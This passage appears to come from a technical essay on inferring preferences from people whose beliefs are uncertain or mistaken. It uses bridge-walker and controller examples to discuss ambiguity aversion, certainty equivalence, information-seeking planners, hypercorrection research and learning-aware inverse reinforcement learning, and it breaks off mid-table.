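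Some hedges are also better evidence of uncertainty than the long route, which a walker certain that the bridge is closed would also prefer. For example, a riverside path might reach the bridge more slowly but involve less backtracking, making it worth 7 if the bridge is open and 4 if it is closed. A walker who is certain either way has a better option, but a risk-neutral walker with p between 1/3 and 2/3 prefers the path. Taking it is therefore evidence of uncertainty, but only weak evidence when α = 1, because a walker with p = 0.5 takes it 45 per cent of the time and one who is certain the bridge is open takes it 26 per cent of the time. The preference learner also has to know the payoffs, since a walker who enjoys the river might take the path without being uncertain about the bridge.

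### Known and unknown odds

The risk-averse walker dislikes a gamble even when they know the odds. Other people mainly dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, a speech he gave as vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, Jefferson (2024) describes ambiguity aversion as a particular concern about uncertainties that people can't easily express as probabilities.

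Suppose a walker thinks the chance that the bridge is open could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. In one common model, they judge each option by the least favourable probability in that range. The bridge then scores 2 + 6 × 0.4 = 4.4, so the walker takes the long route. A preference learner that fits a single p to this risk-neutral walker will infer p is below 0.5, although the middle of the walker's range is 0.6.

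The error shows up if we offer the opposite gamble. Suppose a ferry runs only when the bridge is closed, and setting off for it is worth 8 if it is running and 2 if it isn't. The lowest probability the walker considers for the ferry running is 0.2, so its worst-case value is 3.2 and they refuse it too. A risk-neutral walker with a single p would take either the bridge or the ferry unless p was exactly 0.5.

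Risk aversion could still explain refusing both gambles, since the walker with logarithmic utility refuses both whenever p is between about 0.34 and 0.66. To separate the two motives, an experimenter could show the walker a reliable record of the bridge being open on 60 per cent of days. The ambiguity-averse walker now knows the probability and crosses, because 5.6 is more than 5. The risk-averse walker who already had p = 0.6 learns nothing and still takes the long route.

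### One action, three explanations

When actions vary continuously, a hedge can be exactly what someone with a confident false belief would do. Consider a controller who wants to bring a quantity x to zero, such as a boat's distance from the middle of a channel. An action u moves x to x + bu, where b is how strongly the action works, and the controller pays the square of the result. If the controller's belief about b has mean m and variance v, the expected cost is:

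x² + 2mxu + (m² + v)u²

This is lowest at u = −mx/(m² + v). The variance makes the action smaller, because a larger action also magnifies any error about b. With m = 1 and v = 0.5, the best action is −x/1.5. Someone who is certain that b = 1.5 also chooses −x/1.5, since they expect it to bring x exactly to zero. So does someone who knows that b = 1 but pays an effort cost of 0.5u². From x = 3, all three make the same move:

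| Controller | Belief about b | Effort cost | Action | Position they expect on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Mean 1, variance 0.5 | None | −2 | 1 |
| Certain | Exactly 1.5 | None | −2 | 0 |
| Dislikes effort | Exactly 1 | 0.5u² | −2 | 1 |

If b is really 1, the certain controller is confidently mistaken. A preference learner that assumes the controller knows the true value of b will attribute the small movement to a dislike of effort that neither of the other two has.

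Noisy choice doesn't help tell these controllers apart. For the controller who dislikes effort, the cost of an action is (x + u)² + 0.5u², which is the same function of u as the cautious controller's expected cost. Under softmax choice with the same α, their first moves therefore have the same distribution. The certain controller's cost is 1.5 times this function plus a term that doesn't depend on u, so that controller's first moves also have this distribution if its α is two-thirds as large.

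The equivalence also holds more generally. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give the best single action for a system in which x becomes ax + bu plus random noise. In the notation used here, with an effort cost of Uu², it is:

u = −amx / (U + v + m²)

The variance v and the effort cost U appear only as a sum, so an observer cannot distinguish the controller's caution from an equal dislike of effort, or from a mix of the two.

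When v is very large, a cautious controller hardly acts. With m = 1 and v = 99, the best single action is −x/100, which looks like the behaviour of someone who barely cares where x ends up. The controller also learns little from such small actions. If the random noise has variance w, a move u reduces the variance of the belief from v to vw/(u²v + w). From x = 3 with w = 1, the cautious move of −0.03 reduces v from 99 to about 91, whereas a move of −3 would reduce it to 0.11. Klenske and Hennig call this the "turn-off phenomenon", in which the controller can remain inactive and learn little even when x is large.

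### Caution is not the only response to doubt

Doubt can make people bolder, but a familiar argument in economics is that it calls for smaller actions. Jefferson traces this idea to William Brainard, who argued in 1967 that central banks should respond more cautiously to shocks when they are unsure how powerful monetary policy is.

*The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, compares uncertainty about the power of an interest-rate change with uncertainty about how long a shock persists. In its simple model, the policymaker wants to bring a variable back to target over many periods. The paper finds the policy with the lowest average loss across 1,000 draws of the uncertain parameter. Uncertainty about the power of policy led to a weaker response than using the average parameter value, and uncertainty about persistence led to a stronger one.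 When persistence is uncertain, acting too strongly is the less harmful mistake, because an overshoot soon disappears if persistence is low, while an undershoot lasts a long time if it is high.

Ambiguity aversion can also make a response stronger. Jefferson says that when policymakers can't or won't assign probabilities, the appropriate response is often stronger than it would be if they were certain. A strong response can therefore come from doubt about persistence, ambiguity aversion, or a confident belief that weak action won't work. A preference learner can't tell which from the size of the response alone.

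### What later actions add

Suppose the true value of b is 1, there is no random noise, and each of the three controllers plans one step at a time. After the first move, x is 1. The cautious controller can infer from the change in x that b = 1, and now moves by −1, which brings x to zero. The controller who dislikes effort moves by −0.67, as does the certain controller if they never revise their belief, and the two continue to match. If moving took no effort, they would differ, because only the controller who dislikes effort would start making full corrections. The next section covers how demonstrators react to repeated evidence.

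With random noise, the cautious controller changes more gradually. With w = 1, the first move reduces v from 0.5 to 0.17. If the result leaves m at 1, the next action is about −x/1.17. A controller who knows that b varies randomly from step to step, with mean 1 and variance 0.5, has nothing more to learn and keeps choosing −x/1.5.

Sometimes further steps don't help distinguish the two controllers. If b is really 1.5 and there is no noise, the cautious controller learns this from the first move. They chose −x/1.5 on that move out of caution, and when something next pushes x away from zero, they choose it again because they now know b. Their actions match those of the controller who was certain from the start.

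An uncertain demonstrator who plans ahead behaves more distinctively. A controller with at least two moves left may use the first partly as a test, because a larger move reveals more about b. In a two-step example, Klenske and Hennig used repeated random sampling to estimate the expected cost of each possible first move. The lowest-cost moves were on either side of zero, so the controller did best by disturbing the system to learn about it.

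*An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019) simulates a controller that starts at x = 5 with a belief about b of mean 1 and variance 10. Under this belief, b has about a 38 per cent chance of being negative, which would make every action work backwards. At the first step, the controller tests several strategies, including moving away from the target. It then explores less and steers x to zero. A fixed belief that b = 11 or a dislike of effort would match the one-step cautious action of −x/11, but neither would explain an early move away from the target.

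Straub and colleagues show that long records can separate some of these influences. They simulated an arm reaching for targets under 100 different settings of its effort cost, its cost for moving too fast at the end, its movement noise and its observation noise. From 50 trajectories per setting, their program estimated all four quantities with a median error of 11 per cent. The standard IRL method from their light-dark tests had a median error of 93 per cent. Each simulated arm was controlled using its true noise levels, so the experiment separates effort from known noise but doesn't test whether effort can be separated from doubt about how the arm works.

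### When only the mean matters

Doubt about x may not change the best action, even though doubt about b does. Suppose the controller knows that b = 1 but can't see x clearly, and their belief about x has mean μ and variance s². The expected loss from u is (μ + u)² + s². The best action is −μ whatever s² is, so a controller who is very unsure of x acts the same as one who is certain that x = μ.

This property is called certainty equivalence. It holds over any number of steps in linear systems with quadratic costs, known dynamics and Gaussian noise that actions can't affect. *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* credits Henri Theil with showing in 1964 that it holds for economic policy when uncertainty adds to an outcome without changing the effect of an action.

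Each condition matters. With a quadratic cost, the variance appears in a separate term that u doesn't affect. With a lopsided cost, such as a channel with rocks on only one side, a skipper less sure of the boat's position would steer further from the rocks. Unknown dynamics would bring back the term vu². And if actions can't affect how much the observations reveal, the controller can't reduce future uncertainty by acting differently, and so has no reason to act in order to learn.

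In such a system, a preference learner that knows the controller's estimate μ can infer how much the controller dislikes effort without knowing how sure they are. With an effort cost of Uu², the best action is −μ/(1 + U), which again doesn't depend on the variance s². Uncertainty does affect how far a new observation moves μ, so it can affect later actions even though it doesn't change the response to a given estimate.

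*Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) examines the condition about information. An action has a dual effect if it changes both the state of the system and what the controller will know. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse showed that certainty equivalence holds in a class of problems when actions don't affect the estimation error, and argued that it holds only then. Derpich and Yüksel later found an error in the second claim and gave a counterexample.

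Wang and colleagues describe another case in which uncertainty may not affect a controller's actions. In their model, the controller observes θu plus noise, where θ is unknown, so larger actions always reveal more about θ. Acting on the average estimate can still be best at a given step if the expected future cost doesn't depend on the action. For example, the future cost might be θ² whatever the controller does later. Learning θ would let the controller predict that cost but not reduce it, so experimenting wouldn't help. The result covers one planning step at a time, and Wang and colleagues do not try to establish when it holds at every step of a plan.

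### When position affects what someone can see

Many observations become clearer as the observer moves closer. Corva (2026) shows in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* that this alone can break certainty equivalence, even when the dynamics are linear and known.

In Corva's smallest example, the controller can stay at an estimated position of 0 or move to 2. Either way, the variance of their belief is 2 before they make a new observation. If the observation noise has variance 1 everywhere, the observation reduces the belief variance to 0.67 in both places. Suppose instead that the noise variance is 1 + x², evaluated at the estimated position, as Corva does. The noise variance is then 1 at position 0 and 5 at position 2, so the observation reduces the belief variance to 0.67 at 0 but only to 1.43 at 2. The controller gains 0.55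 nats of information by staying and 0.17 by moving.

Corva's agents seek information as part of their objective. A controller who only wants to minimise cost would value the clearer view because it helps them choose their next action. If they can make one final correction, and their cost is then the square of the remaining error, their expected cost is 0.67 after observing from 0 and 1.43 after observing from 2, so they would accept up to 0.76 in other costs to stay at 0. Going to where the view is better can therefore be evidence of doubt, as it was in the room with the light.

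### Planners who don't look ahead to new information

An uncertain demonstrator may also fail to seek useful information because of how they plan. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced an approximation called QMDP, which makes planning with a hidden state much easier. It works out how much each action would be worth if the state were known, then averages over the belief:

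Q(b, a) ≈ Σ b(s) Q(s, a)

*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that this amounts to assuming all uncertainty about the state will disappear after one step. The planner weighs the possible states when choosing its next action, but expects to know the true state afterwards, whichever action it takes. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) points out that any reduction in such a planner's uncertainty is therefore incidental.

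Suppose the notice is back, but at the start of a path that both routes share before they divide. A QMDP walker with p = 0.6 expects to know whether the bridge is open by the time they reach the fork. They value walking on at 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8 and reading the notice at 6.3, so they pass it without reading it. At the fork they still don't know. The bridge is now worth 5.6 and the long route 5, so they take the bridge and find it closed. A walker who is certain the bridge is open would also skip the notice and take the bridge. A preference learner that models the walker as a full belief-state planner will therefore infer that p is above 5/6.

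The QMDP walker's doubts still affect how they weigh the routes. With p = 0.4, they take the long route at the fork. With p = 0.6, they would also take it if a larger penalty for turning back reduced the value of a closed bridge from 2 to 0, because the bridge's expected value would then be only 4.8. The certain walker would still set off over the bridge. Changing the stakes can therefore reveal doubt in someone who never seeks information.

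If the notice is moved to the fork, the same walker stops to read it. They value reading it at 6.3, more than either route, because they expect to know the truth after any delay, so they would stop just as readily at a blank notice. A planner who understands the value of information would assign 5.1 to stopping at the blank notice and set off instead. An experimenter could offer a pause that reveals nothing to test whether someone is seeking information or merely delaying.

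*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) describes a related approximation, hindsight optimisation, and argues that neither method gives a planner a reason to gather information, because one assumes the planner can't change its uncertainty and the other assumes the uncertainty will disappear on its own.

Even planners that look ahead can undervalue information when planning time is short. POMCP, a widely used planning program, simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the actions that seem most promising. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) explains that these are often not the actions that gather information, because gathering information delays the reward. Its benefit may appear only if the simulation follows it with a particular sequence of actions. POMCP would get the values right with unlimited planning time, but with a limited number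 of simulations it can be uncertain and still fail to gather useful information that is within reach.

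## Surprise and revision after correction

Demonstrators who never look for information often receive it anyway. A walker who ignores the notice and sets off across the closed bridge still discovers that it is closed, and their reaction can help show how sure they had been that it was open.

### Measuring surprise

The surprise of an event, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the demonstrator had given it. If a walker thinks a bridge is open with probability p, the surprise of finding it closed is −log₂(1 − p). That is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 1.3 bits at p = 0.6, 4.3 bits at p = 0.95 and 10 bits at p = 0.999. The surprise grows without limit as p approaches 1.

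A reasonable belief can still lead to a large surprise. If the bridge is open on 95 per cent of days, a walker with p = 0.95 has the odds right, but will still get a surprise of 4.3 bits when it is closed, about once in twenty trips.

A large surprise doesn't always change someone's mind either. In the earlier calculation, a "closed" reading from the notice, which is right 85 per cent of the time, lowers p = 0.6 to 0.21 but leaves p = 1 unchanged. Yet the certain walker is more surprised by the reading, at 2.7 bits compared with 1.2 bits for the uncertain walker.

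### When something impossible happens

The walker who is certain that the bridge is open can dismiss a closure notice as unreliable, but cannot explain finding the bridge closed. This walker gave that observation a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero and gives no new belief. A real person would think of an explanation, such as having come to the wrong bridge, but a model with p = 1 contains no such possibility. A preference learner therefore needs a further assumption about what the walker believes next. One such assumption is fixed internal dynamics, under which the walker still believes that the bridge is open.

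Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposes the hypothesis testing model. In this model, a person has several theories, each of which assigns probabilities to events, and acts only on the most plausible one. If that theory gave an event a probability above some threshold, the person updates by Bayes' rule as usual. Otherwise they reweigh all the theories in light of the event and adopt whichever now ranks highest.

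Suppose a walker has three theories about the bridge:

| Theory | Weight at first | Probability it gives to a closed bridge | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Open on half of days, at random | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Shut for the season | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |

The walker acts on the theory that the bridge is always open, so they don't read the notice. When they find the bridge closed, they switch to the theory that it is shut for the season, and go straight from being certain it is open to being certain it is closed. A walker who averaged over the theories would have started with p = 0.79, low enough to make the notice worth reading. Someone can therefore act as if they had no doubts while still having other theories to fall back on.

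With a threshold of zero, the person abandons a theory only when something it ruled out happens. With a threshold of 0.1, the person abandons it after any surprise of 3.3 bits or more, so a walker with p = 0.95 would also start again on finding the bridge closed. The 2010 working paper version motivates this with evidence that people, including experts, overreact to news they had thought unlikely. Ortoleva also explains there that behaviour doesn't determine a unique set of theories, because an observer can identify a theory only after an event that makes the person use it.

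Economists had proposed other solutions. With lexicographic beliefs, a person has an ordered list of beliefs and uses a later one only if events contradict those before it. A conditional probability system specifies what the person would believe after each possible event, including events with probability zero. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, considers a person who replaces a model when it fails a test. Someone who does so only rarely remains nearly consistent over time, and a person betting against them could make only a small sure profit from the inconsistency.

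A person may also encounter an event they had never considered. Under "reverse Bayesianism", such an event doesn't change how likely they think the old possibilities are relative to each other. For example, a walker might have considered only whether a bridge would be quiet or crowded, and thought quiet three times as likely. After finding the bridge closed, the walker would still think quiet three times as likely as crowded on days when it is open. In an experiment by Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann, participants did not systematically depart from this rule when the new situation contained elements of the old one.

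### Confidence and resistance to evidence

How sure someone is of an outcome doesn't determine how much evidence it takes to change their mind. Suppose again that the bridge is open on some unknown share of days, at random, and that the walker starts as if they had already seen A open days and B closed ones. One closed day lowers the walker's probability that the bridge is open from A/(A + B) to A/(A + B + 1), a relative drop of 1/(A + B + 1) whatever the starting probability. The table shows what happens to five walkers who find the bridge closed day after day.

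| Walker's prior | Probability of an open bridge at first | Surprise on the first closed day | Probability after one closed day | After ten | Closed days needed to fall below one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.33 | 0.08 | 1 |
| A = 0.95, B = 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.3 bits | 0.48 | 0.09 | 1 |
| A = 19, B = 1 | 0.95 | 4.3 bits | 0.90 | 0.63 | 19 |
| Certain the share is 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0.50 | Never |
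| Certain the share is 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.3 bits | 0.95 | 0.95 | Never |

Three of these walkers are equally confident on the first morning, and the first closed day surprises them equally. One changes their mind at once, one takes nineteen days and one never does. The walker who is certain that the share of open days is exactly one half can't predict each morning whether the bridge will be open, and doesn't revise that belief after finding out. A walker can therefore be unsure of today's outcome and still not respond to evidence about the rule.

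Slow revision is also hard to distinguish from no revision in a short record. Suppose there is no notice and each walker plans one trip at a time, preferring the bridge while its probability of being open is above one half. The walker with A = 19 and B = 1 sets off for the closed bridge on eighteen mornings in a row. Over those days, a perfect planner who is certain that the share is 0.95 does the same. If choices are noisy, with α = 1, the learning walker takes the bridge 94 per cent of the time at first and 69 per cent after ten closed days, while the certain walker stays at 94 per cent. But an observer would need to watch many similar walkers to measure the difference.

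### Reading the reaction

At the closed bridge, an observer can see whether the walker has a fallback ready, how long they pause and whether they look surprised. On later trips, the observer can see how soon the walker changes route and whether they repeat the error. Habit, poor memory and slow learning make all these signs harder to interpret.

A fallback is informative if it took preparation. Suppose there is no notice, and working out the long route subtracts a further 0.4 if the walker does it at home and 1.5 if they do it at the closed bridge. Working it out at home is better when 1.5(1 − p) is more than 0.4, so when p is below about 0.73. The walker with p = 0.6 therefore sets off with a plan and can turn back onto the long route without hesitating. A walker with p = 0.9 has to improvise if the bridge is closed, as the certain walker does, so improvising suggests that someone thought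 a closure was unlikely, but not that they had ruled it out. Speed at the bridge can also mislead, because a walker who takes the long route every week will turn onto it at once however sure they were that the bridge was open, and one who hesitates may have made a plan and forgotten it. Marking the route on a map before leaving is better evidence of doubt than turning back quickly.

The length of a pause depends on both surprise and the time needed to make a new plan. Someone who expected trouble at the bridge may still stand there for a minute because two fallbacks look equally good. Comparing the pause with the same person's pauses at obstacles they knew about partly separates surprise from planning time, but this requires several obstacles of similar difficulty.

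A look of surprise is more direct, though people can hide or fake it. It also depends on memory, since a walker who has forgotten yesterday's trip may be just as surprised today, and an observer could mistake forgetfulness for a belief that resists evidence. Surprise at success can help here. Finding the bridge open carries 0.7 bits of surprise for a walker who gave that a probability of p = 0.6, and none for a walker who was certain of it. Someone who crosses without trouble and looks relieved probably had doubts.

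The speed of revision depends on how a person learns as well as what they believed. Consider a slow learner who starts at 0.95 and reduces their estimate by 1/21 of itself after each closed day. Their first step, to 0.90, is the same as that of the walker with A = 19 and B = 1. They fall below one half after fourteen closed days, while the walker takes nineteen, and noisy choices could easily hide that difference. Watching the person learn about something they had no prior opinion on would help, because a slow learner should be slow there too, while someone with a firm belief about this bridge need not be.

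A repeated error is the weakest of these signs on its own. A commuter may know the bridge is closed and walk there out of habit, or may have forgotten. The repeated trip may also be reasonable. Someone who correctly believes the bridge opens at random on 60 per cent of days should try it every morning, even though they will sometimes have to turn back. A reminder just before setting out should stop the forgetful commuter, and perhaps the habitual one, but not the one who knows the bridge opens on most days.

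### How people correct confident errors

Butterfield and Metcalfe found in 2001 that the errors people were surest of were the easiest to correct, an effect now called hypercorrection. They had expected these errors to be the hardest to correct, but confidence does not always come with resistance to correction. Their participants answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and saw the right answer after each error. Later they faced some of the questions again, wrote three answers to each, and starred the one they thought correct.

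*The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006) gives figures from a 2001 conference poster. Participants corrected 61 per cent of their low-confidence errors, 81 per cent of their medium-confidence errors and 87 per cent of their high-confidence errors. They still listed the old error among their three answers in 77 per cent of the high-confidence cases and 51 per cent of the low-confidence ones, so they hadn't simply forgotten what they used to think. When both the old error and the right answer came to mind, they nearly always starred the right one.

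The 2006 paper tested whether surprise was responsible. While the right answer was on the screen, a faint tone sometimes sounded, and participants had to press a key when they heard it. A correction that held their attention should make them miss more tones. In two experiments, with 36 and 39 students after exclusions, participants missed more tones after confident errors than after hesitant ones. They were also more likely to remember a correction if they had missed the tone that came with it. The share of errors corrected rose from 73 per cent at low confidence to 82 per cent at high confidence in one experiment, and from 67 to 77 per cent in the other. These differences were smaller than in the 2001 figures.

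Participants also missed more tones when a hesitant answer turned out to be right, which supports the idea that success surprises people who had doubts. However, one missed tone is weak evidence of how sure a person had been, because the correlation between confidence in an error and hearing the tone was about −0.2 in both experiments, on a scale from −1 to 1. Butterfield and Metcalfe also describe brain recordings in which a response associated with novelty, about a third of a second after the feedback, was larger after confident errors.

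Surprise is only part of the explanation. People tend to make confident errors on subjects they know something about, where the right answer is often already familiar and so easier to learn. After controlling for question difficulty, the average correlation between confidence and correction was only 0.11, though still reliably above zero.

Later work has replicated the effect and found limits to it. *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010) found that delaying the feedback did not reduce it and that trick questions did not cause it. In *Memory and truth*, participants sometimes received a false correction after making an error, and they learned false corrections better, too, when they had been more confident in the error. A preference learner therefore can't assume that a demonstrator who readily accepts a correction now has a true belief. The effect can also partly fade, as indicated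 by the title of Butler, Fazio and Marsh's paper *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*. Someone who repeats an error a week after correction may have accepted the correction at the time. *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) notes that most of the research had used trivia questions in laboratories.

Hypercorrection goes against what Bayes' rule alone would predict. Suppose a friend who is right 99 per cent of the time reports that a bridge is closed. A walker who had put the probability that it was open at 0.6 should lower it to about 0.015, while one who had put it at 0.95 should lower it only to about 0.16. The experiments, however, measured which answer people gave later, and that depends on how well they remembered the correction as well as how much they believed it.

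The experiments also used corrections that settled the question. Once the right answer about a type of rock appeared on the screen, participants had little reason to defend a wrong one. Finding a bridge closed on one day is much weaker evidence about how often it is open, so hypercorrection gives no reason to expect the walker with A = 19 and B = 1 to change their mind quickly. But it does mean that a quick change of mind after a clear correction is not a sign of earlier doubt.

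Correcting a fact may also leave a person's general confidence largely unchanged. In *Inverse Hypercorrection of Metacognitive Errors*, participants predicted which word would follow an image and rated how sure they were. They adjusted their confidence more after being underconfident than after being overconfident. A walker who was just wrong about one bridge may therefore be almost as sure about the next.

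### Inferring preferences from people who are still learning

A preference learner that treats a demonstrator's beliefs as fixed must attribute a change of route to noise or to a change in what the demonstrator wants. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan model the demonstrator's learning instead. Their simulated demonstrators start with an estimate of zero for the value of every action, update the estimates after each run through the task, and choose actions by softmax. For each candidate reward, the program computes what the demonstrator would have learned from the recorded experience so far, then adjusts the probability of that reward according to how well the resulting estimates predict the next run.

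A demonstrator who is still learning can reveal more about their preferences than one who already knows what each action does. In Giles and Chan's simplest example, a person chooses between two actions, one of which usually produces an apple and the other a banana. If the fruit is instead completely random, an expert knows that the choice doesn't matter and keeps picking at random, so their actions reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A learner who likes apples and happens to get one becomes more likely to repeat the action. This change in behaviour reveals the preference, even though the learner is wrong to think the action makes an apple more likely.

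The learning demonstrator's advantage over the expert depends on how noisy the choices are. In a 5-by-5 grid with 25 candidate rewards, the learning demonstrator could be more informative when choices were noisy, but the expert was more informative otherwise.

It also depends on knowing that the demonstrator is learning. When the program wrongly assumed a fixed policy in the grid, it gave the true reward a probability barely above the 4 per cent it started with, even after 181 runs. The early runs misled it most. Getting the details of the learning process wrong did less harm. For one type of learner, the program still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent under most of the settings it might have assumed.

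Giles and Chan see this as support for letting people practise before collecting data. Practice makes a fixed policy a better assumption, but waiting until afterwards loses the period in which changes in behaviour could have been informative. All their demonstrators were simulated, and none began with a confident false belief about the dynamics.

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, fit the learning process itself. They represent a person's internal model by a set of numbers θ, such as an estimate of a robot's inertia, which changes with experience:

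θₜ₊₁ = f(θ₀, all states up to t + 1, all actions up to t)

The program uses a neural network for f. It searches for the network and the starting value θ₀ that make the recorded actions most likely, assuming that the person chooses by softmax given their current θ. It approximates the dynamics as linear and the reward as quadratic to keep the calculation manageable.

This person always plans as if the current θ were exactly right. They revise after a mistake but never act on doubt, so they would not read a notice or prepare a fallback. Revising after a correction is therefore not enough to show that someone had acknowledged their uncertainty.

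Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated learners whose internal models they knew. Some adjusted θ a little after every observation, and others ignored any discrepancy below a threshold. In both cases, the network's estimates of θ became more accurate as it got better at explaining the actions.

They then recorded 12 people learning to steer a robot arm with finger gestures, and used the fitted network to help teach 10 others. The arm was biased in one direction, and the teaching program exaggerated this bias at first so that people would notice it sooner. With teaching, participants' actions were closer to optimal for the real arm (F(1, 19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). But participants did not report understanding the robot any better, so their reports would have been a poor measure of how much they had learned.

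Nobody could observe the participants' real internal models, so better steering is only indirect evidence that the network had captured their learning. Tian and colleagues also warn that if a person has some other bias, such as short-sighted planning, the network's model of how the person learns will shift to compensate. The method is meant to separate beliefs from other causes of behaviour, but it can't separate them from causes it leaves out.

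One of their simulations also shows how easily belief and preference can be confused. A simulated person steers the arm towards one of three trays without noticing that only one has room. The robot pushes towards the tray with room until the person aims for it too. In the model, the person's goal has changed, but the person may have wanted a tray with room all along and only now discovered which one it is. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the reward could be constant while the subgoals change. A preference learner that recorded a new liking for that tray would predict wrongly if a different tray were the one with room tomorrow.

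### Choices after the correction

Once a demonstrator understands a correction, their belief on that point is known, so their choices are clearer evidence of what they want. Suppose one walker is certain the bridge is open, while another knows it is closed but gets 6 points of pleasure from standing on the riverbank. Without a notice, both value heading for the bridge at 8 and taking the long route at 5. With α = 1, each chooses the bridge 95 per cent of the time, so their first trips don't distinguish them.

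Once both walkers know the bridge is closed, the mistaken walker values the riverbank route at 2 and takes it only 5 per cent of the time, while the walker who likes the riverbank still takes it 95 per cent of the time. A single trip after the correction therefore favours one explanation over the other by about 20 to 1.

The demonstrator has to understand the correction, and seeing it may not be enough. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied language models carrying out household tasks in a text-based simulation. In one example, a model receives a description of a counter with a knife on it and then goes looking for a knife. Across 100 such cases, yes-or-no questions indicated that the new observation had barely changed a false belief formed just before it. Stating the true situation outright corrected the beliefs and raised the success rate. The researchers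 picked these cases because the models had ignored an observation, so the cases don't show how often this happens. But a preference learner that assumed the model knew everything in its record would conclude that the model didn't want the knife on the counter.

Choices after a correction also give evidence only about the options that remain. Once the walker knows the bridge is closed, their choice of route can reveal how much they mind turning back, but not how much they gain from an open bridge. To learn about both, an observer needs trips when the walker knows the bridge is open and trips when they know it is closed.

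An observer who has seen both kinds of trip can work out the walker's earlier belief. Suppose a walker takes the bridge 95 per cent of the time when they know it is open, 5 per cent when they know it is closed, and 65 per cent when they don't know. The log odds are about 3, −3 and 0.6. Under softmax choice, the log odds rise linearly with p, from −3 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1, so 0.6 corresponds to p = 0.6. The observer doesn't need to know α, provided it is the same on every trip. The walker's belief must also stay the same across the uninformed trips. That is a reasonable assumption if they are sure how often the bridge opens, but not if they learn something new on each trip.

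## What each assumption does to the inferred reward

Before a correction, the same action can support very different rewards, depending on what the preference learner assumes the demonstrator believes. For example, the two original walkers both have stakes g of 3. The long route is worth 5, and the bridge is worth 5 + g if open and 5 − g if closed. Reading the notice subtracts 0.5. The certain walker takes the bridge without reading the notice, and the unsure walker, with p = 0.6, reads it.

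### Two walkers and four assumptions

To begin with, suppose that both walkers choose perfectly and that the preference learner sees one first choice from each.

If the learner assumes that both walkers know the bridge is closed, it can explain the certain walker's trip only if that walker gets at least 3 points of enjoyment from the walk to the bridge. This is because, with stakes of 3 (which a map could supply), heading for a closed bridge is worth 2 points and the long route is worth 5. The unsure walker seems to give up 0.5 points to read something they already know, so the learner must infer that they get at least 0.5 points of enjoyment from reading notices.

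If the learner assumes a belief p of at least one half and leaves the stakes open, the notice is worth (1 − p)g by the price formula. Reading it is better when (1 − p)g is more than 0.5, which means g is above 0.5/(1 − p).

At p = 0.6 that threshold is 1.25. The learner infers that the certain walker, who didn't read, has stakes of at most 1.25 and so cares little about the detour, and that the unsure walker, who did read, has stakes of at least 1.25. At p = 0.95 the threshold is 10. At p = 1 there is no threshold, because reading is 0.5 worse than setting off whatever the stakes. The learner then has to treat the unsure walker's reading as a liking for notices or as a mistake.

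| Belief the learner assumes | Inferred from the certain walker, who takes the bridge unread | Inferred from the unsure walker, who reads the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the bridge is closed | Enjoys the walk to the bridge by at least 3 | Enjoys notices by at least 0.5 |
| Unsure, p = 0.6 | Stakes of at most 1.25 | Stakes of at least 1.25 (correct) |
| Nearly certain it is open, p = 0.95 | Stakes of at most 10 | Stakes of at least 10 |
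| Certain it is open, p = 1 | Stakes above 0 (correct) | No finite stakes fit, so a taste of at least 0.5 or a slip |

If a method treats a confident person as unsure, it infers stakes that are too low, because an unsure person with much to lose would have checked. The opposite mistake, treating an unsure person as confident, leads it to infer stakes that are too high or a preference the person doesn't have. In the light-dark experiment, for example, the demonstrator took a detour to see better, and the standard IRL method inferred a preference for being on the right of the room.

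Even the correct assumptions don't fully determine the reward. A learner that knows the certain walker's belief can infer only that the walker prefers an open bridge to the long route. It needs another source, such as the map, to infer how strong that preference is.

Small errors in the assumed belief also matter much more near certainty. Raising the assumed p from 0.60 to 0.61 moves the threshold from 1.25 to 1.28, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 moves the threshold from 25 to 50.

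### Noisy choices and unequal losses

With softmax choice and a long record, the learner can estimate the stakes instead of only bounding them. It has two kinds of evidence. One is how often walkers read the notice compared with setting off over the bridge, and the other is how often they set off over the bridge compared with taking the long route, which is worth (2p − 1)g less. If the true belief is p and the learner assumes p̂, the two kinds of evidence give these estimates:

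- from reading: g(1 − p)/(1 − p̂)
- from routes: g(2p − 1)/(2p̂ − 1)

A wrong p̂ pushes the two estimates in opposite directions. When the certain walker is treated as unsure, the reading evidence gives stakes of 0 and the route evidence gives 15, because someone with only a slight lean towards "open" would need very high stakes to favour the bridge so consistently. When the unsure walker is treated as 95 per cent sure, the reading evidence gives 24 and the route evidence about 0.7. The pattern in the table therefore comes from the reading evidence, and it reverses if there is no notice to read.

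When the learner fits a single g to all the first choices by maximum likelihood, the result depends on how noisy the walkers are:

| Walker | Belief the learner assumes | Inferred stakes, α = 1 | Inferred stakes, α = 4 |
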